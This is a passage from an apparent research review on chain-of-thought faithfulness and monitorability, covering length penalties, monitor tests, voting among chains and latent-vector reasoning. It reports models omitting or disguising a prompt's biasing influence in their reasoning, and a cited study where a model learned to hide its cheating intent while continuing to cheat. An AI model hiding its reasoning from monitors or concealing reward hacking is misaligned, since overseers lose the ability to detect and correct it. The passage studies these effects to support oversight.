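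They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helped other models predict the tested model's behaviour. For example, a predictor saw details of one patient, the tested model's answer on whether that patient had diabetes, and its reasoning. The predictor then guessed what the tested model would say about a similar patient. If $a_{\text{cot}}$ is the predictor's accuracy with the reasoning and $a_{\text{no}}$ its accuracy without it, the score is

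$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

If the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the score is 33%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and lowered its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and of Olmo3-7B by 29% without lowering their scores. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

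Most of the losses came from models giving less consistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Across the 15 versions, changes in faithfulness correlated with changes in consistency at 0.87, but with changes in length at only 0.46.

On the diabetes task before training, Olmo3-7B said yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it said yes in 91% of its answers about diabetic patients, about half of those about prediabetic patients, and a quarter of those about patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The answers are also worse for anyone who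 needs the model to answer consistently about the same patient.

The reasoning also became less informative in cases where a small change to the input changed the model's answer, which is where a reader would most want to know what made the difference. In these cases, the original models' reasoning had already made predictors 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than they were without any reasoning. After training, accuracy fell by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 versions.

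### What a monitor can still detect

The same study also tested monitorability by having a monitoring model read only the chain of thought and judge whether something in the prompt had influenced the answer. The score, adapted from work by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, is high only if the monitor detects real influence with few false alarms.

The trained models remained mostly as monitorable as the originals. For one test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used emails and notes, developed by Gema and colleagues, that reveal a user's preferences. No trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below its original model's, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. A short chain of reasoning still has room to mention that a user leans left, since that can take just one sentence.

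The other test used medical questions with an added sentence claiming that most doctors or colleagues would choose a particular wrong answer. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained versions, but by more than 0.2 on all three models for L1 with the 512-token target. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The added sentence's influence disappeared from the reasoning in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the sentence. The monitor classified it as ignored in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence as support for a medical argument, as if the model had reached the conclusion independently. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

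The amount of shortening mattered more than the final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose one safe minimum length for every model.

Earlier studies disagree about whether length penalties reduce monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty reduced it in simple artificial tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' own results suggest that differences in how, and how much, the reasoning was shortened could explain some of this disagreement. Those results come from fairly small models trained only on mathematics, and the tests didn't cover models carrying out long tasks with tools.

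### Voting among several chains

Taking a vote among several chains of thought often improves accuracy, but it's less clear what it does to faithfulness. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, sampled 1, 5 and 20 chains for each of 100 GSM8K problems. He also asked each model for a direct answer and counted a chain as faithful if its answer was different. The results, for 1, 5 and 20 chains, were:

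| Model | Accuracy after voting (%) | Chains counted as faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 → 90.0 → 86.0 | 54.0 → 51.0 → 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0 → 74.3 → 74.3 | 27.0 → 89.1 → 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 → 86.0 → 83.0 | 26.0 → 21.2 → 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0 → 99.0 → 98.0 | 44.0 → 47.6 → 54.1 |

Mehta concludes that voting made Claude much more faithful but less accurate, perhaps because it overthought easy problems. The gain in faithfulness is probably a measurement error, because the test scores each chain separately and sampling four more chains doesn't change the one already written. The average faithfulness score should therefore stay about the same however many chains the model writes.

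The figures for Claude are also hard to reconcile. With one chain per problem, 78% of the chains were right and 27% disagreed with the direct answer, so the direct answer was right on at least 51% of the problems. With five chains per problem, 89% of the chains disagreed with the direct answer. If the chains were still right 78% of the time, the direct answer was right on at most about 33% of the problems. Yet both cases used the same problems and the same request for a direct answer, with a setting meant to remove randomness.

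Some results may also be missing, since a model can't get exactly 74.3% of 100 problems right. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower on GSM8K with one chain than the far weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct did in *Thinking LLMs*, which suggests a problem with the marking or the length limit.

Voting could still affect the reasoning a user reads. If a model has a strong first guess, many of its chains may end with that guess regardless of their steps, and the vote would then favour chains whose steps had the least effect on the answer. A better test would compare the winning and losing chains for the same question.

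### Reasoning without words

A model that reasons in text has to reduce the result of each pass through its layers to a single token. An alternative is to feed the network's internal vectors (long lists of numbers) directly into the next pass. In 2024, Hao and colleagues described a way to train language models to do this. The model can carry forward more information than one token can hold, but its reasoning leaves no text for a person to read.

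Emmons and colleagues list this design among the changes that could end chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning done entirely in vectors would score 0 for both legibility and coverage. Researchers might be able to decode some of it, as Brauer and colleagues did when they found intermediate numbers in a model's activity at filler tokens. But those were simple problems with known steps, and decoding the numbers required access to the network's internals, which most users don't have.

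### Which costs are avoidable

Much of the loss of readability comes from choices in training. In experiments by OpenAI and DeepSeek, reasoning did not stay readable when training rewarded only correct answers. DeepSeek's language reward fixed one part of the problem, the mixing of languages, with little loss in answer quality. The effect of shortening the reasoning also depended on the method, since some versions stayed as faithful with far fewer tokens.

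Rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning is riskier. In R1's final stage of training, the helpfulness reward model scored only the reply, but the safety reward model scored the reasoning too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide the intention and keep cheating. A grader given only the text can reward reasoning that looks faithful even if the model didn't use it. For a similar reason, Emmons and colleagues advise against using their legibility and coverage scores as training rewards.

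Making a model rely on written steps can also lower answer quality, and seems to do so most when the model could have answered without them. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, factored decomposition beat direct answers by 6 points on HotpotQA and 4 on StrategyQA, where many questions combine several facts. It scored 2.3 points lower than direct answers on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA, a test on which Lanham and colleagues had found that a similar model hardly used its reasoning.
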